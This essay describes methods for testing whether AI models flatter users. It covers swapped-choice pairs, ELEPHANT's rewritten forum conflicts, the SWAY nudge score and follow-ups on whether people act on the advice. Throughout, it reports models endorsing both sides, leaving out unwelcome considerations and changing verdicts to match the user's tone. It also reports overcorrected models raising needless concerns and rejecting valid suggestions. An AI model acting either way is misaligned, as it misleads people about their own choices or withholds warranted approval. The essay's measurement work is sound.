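An assistant can sometimes be right to endorse both choices. The two options may be about equally good, or the better one may depend on taste. Someone who took the new job may care more about the work, and someone who stayed may care more about living near her mother, so each choice is some evidence of what the person values. The assistant may also be endorsing how the person decided, since people can weigh the same facts carefully and reach either answer.

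A fair test therefore needs pairs in which the person states an aim that makes one option clearly better. If both versions of Nadia say their only aim was to save as much as possible for a deposit on a flat, the new job is the worse choice. The tester can also include pairs in which neither option is better, and not fault the assistant for endorsing both. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) deals with a similar problem in its benchmark, SycoDrift, which labels each user's claim for validity, stakes and openness so that a grader can tell appropriate agreement from agreement with a claim that needs correcting.

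A tester who only counts endorsements will miss replies that don't endorse the choice but are slanted because they leave out the rent. Conlon and Schwardmann measured this kind of slant by listing 201 considerations and recording which ones the AI model raised. The baseline model was about 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration when that consideration supported the option an undecided user was leaning towards. A tester could similarly compare how often an assistant mentions the rent to the Nadia who took the job and to the Nadia who turned it down.

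### Moral conflicts told from either side

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes a swapped test on moral conflicts. The researchers took 1,591 forum posts whose writers were judged not to be at fault by other users, and had GPT-4o rewrite each post from the other party's point of view. In one original, a daughter asks whether she was wrong to refuse to help her mother, who had told her "you know nothing". In the rewritten version, the mother asks whether she was wrong to say it.

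The models had to answer with only a verdict. On average, the 11 models cleared both parties in 48 percent of the pairs. The rate ranged from 15 percent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68 percent for Llama-3-8B. Choosing each verdict at random, with equal odds, would clear both parties in 25 percent. In some quarrels nobody is at fault, and forum users are not the final authority on morals, but that is unlikely to explain every case in which a model cleared both parties.

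The swap must also preserve the facts. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a student project by Wang, found that 52 percent of the rewritten posts had lost important details. Using only faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate of clearing both sides by 13 percentage points. Changing only Nadia's choice is simpler than retelling a quarrel, but someone should still read both versions to check that the other details match.

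Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated the test on newer models with 1,000 of the pairs. They reached each model through both its consumer app and its API, the connection that programmers use. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both sides in 82.3 percent of pairs through the API but only 43.0 percent in the app, while ChatGPT-5.3's rate was 24 points higher in the app. Results from an API may therefore be a poor guide to the product that someone like Nadia uses. The researchers also sent each prompt to the apps three times. The classification of a pair stayed the same in 91 percent of cases, and labels applied to longer replies, such as whether the model softened its criticism, stayed the same in 76 percent. A tester should therefore send each prompt more than once.

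### How far the answer follows the user

A newer measure doesn't require anyone to decide which answer is right. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, add a sentence to each question that nudges the model toward an answer or away from it, and compare how often it gives that answer. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the score is:

S = log₁₀(share answering A when nudged toward A ÷ share answering A when nudged away from A)

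A score of 0 means that the nudge made no difference, and a score of 1 means that it made the answer ten times as common. To apply this to the assistant with rates of 90 and 88 percent, suppose that refusing to endorse B counts as favouring A. The assistant then favours A 90 percent of the time when the person chose A and 12 percent when she chose B:

log₁₀(0.90 ÷ 0.12) ≈ 0.88

Because this assistant's answer depends mostly on what the person chose, its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and its SWAY score is high.

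On forum conflicts, the six models that Bhalla and Gligorić tested had average scores from 0.13 to 0.52, which correspond to ratios of about 1.3 and 3.3. The models generally gave way more when the user sounded firmer. These were one-word answers to added opinions, so the scores don't show how the models would treat a person's account of something she had done.

Testers also have to vary how the person asks. *SyPS* (2026) argues that a single neutral prompt may understate the risk, because real users often express confidence, distress or a wish for validation. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) shows how to write such variants. One message begins "Everyone at the meeting disliked my idea", a neutral version says only that people were quiet, and a third adds that the writer may be reading too much into it. Nadia could write "I know I did the right thing", "Did I do the right thing?"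 or "I think I've made a mistake". If the assistant's verdict changes while the facts stay the same, it is responding to her mood.

Even small details of a prompt can affect a model's answers. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites research in which formatting changes that kept the meaning the same changed models' accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. A tester can also attribute the choice to someone else to find out whether an assistant is pleasing the user or accepting whatever it reads. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) does this with factual questions, varying whether a wrong answer comes from the user or another source. In Nadia's case, the tester could have a user ask whether a friend was right to take the job.

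### Checking for needless criticism

An assistant could get a perfect score on ELEPHANT's paired verdicts by never clearing anyone of blame. Attempts to reduce flattery can push models toward this. When Cheng, Yu and colleagues told models to be less validating, the models stopped affirming people even where affirmation was appropriate. Adding "when it is appropriate to do so" did not fix this, because the models tended to apply the instruction to every prompt or to none.

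Training models to resist users can also make them reject valid suggestions. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested models on 1,000 questions they had first answered wrongly, with the user then suggesting an answer. Models trained on examples of resisting users accepted only 27.4 to 46.7 percent of valid suggestions. Models also trained to reason about their uncertainty accepted 64.8 to 79.6 percent.

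Bhalla and Gligorić found that telling models not to be sycophantic was unreliable and made some models worse. Having a model work out what it would say if the user had suggested the opposite brought most scores close to zero. But Claude Haiku 4.5, which already tended to resist users on these debate questions, resisted them even more, with a score of −0.37 when users sounded certain.

A test for assistants therefore needs cases like Priya's, in which the person decided carefully and missed nothing important. The tester can count how often the assistant raises a concern too small to change a reasonable person's mind, and how often it doesn't approve a choice that the facts support. An assistant would fail if it warned Priya about the workload, even politely, after she had compared the hours.

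### What people do and regret afterwards

All these tests score replies. To learn whether the replies help, researchers have to ask people later what they did. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, show that this is feasible. They had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed health, careers or relationships, and the rest discussed hobbies. About 95 percent answered follow-up questions two to three weeks later.

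Among people who had discussed a personal issue, 75.6 percent said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5 percent of those who had talked about hobbies. More than 60 percent said they had followed it even when it was rated high-stakes, a rating based partly on how hard the action would be to reverse. Yet those who had discussed personal issues had no better well-being in the longer term than those who had talked about hobbies. The study relied on self-reports and concerned advice about what to do, so it doesn't show how people act on approval of something they have already done.

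A follow-up on approval could ask whether the person kept the choice, reversed it or tried to, and whether she would choose the same way again. It should include people who withdrew, since they can regret withdrawing. For a choice that hurt someone, it could ask whether she has spoken to that person. It should also check the facts behind the decision, because the Claude users who seemed to have acted on false beliefs mostly expressed no regret. If Nadia still thinks her raise covers her rent, she may say she is happy with the decision, so the follow-up should ask what she now earns and what she pays for the flat.
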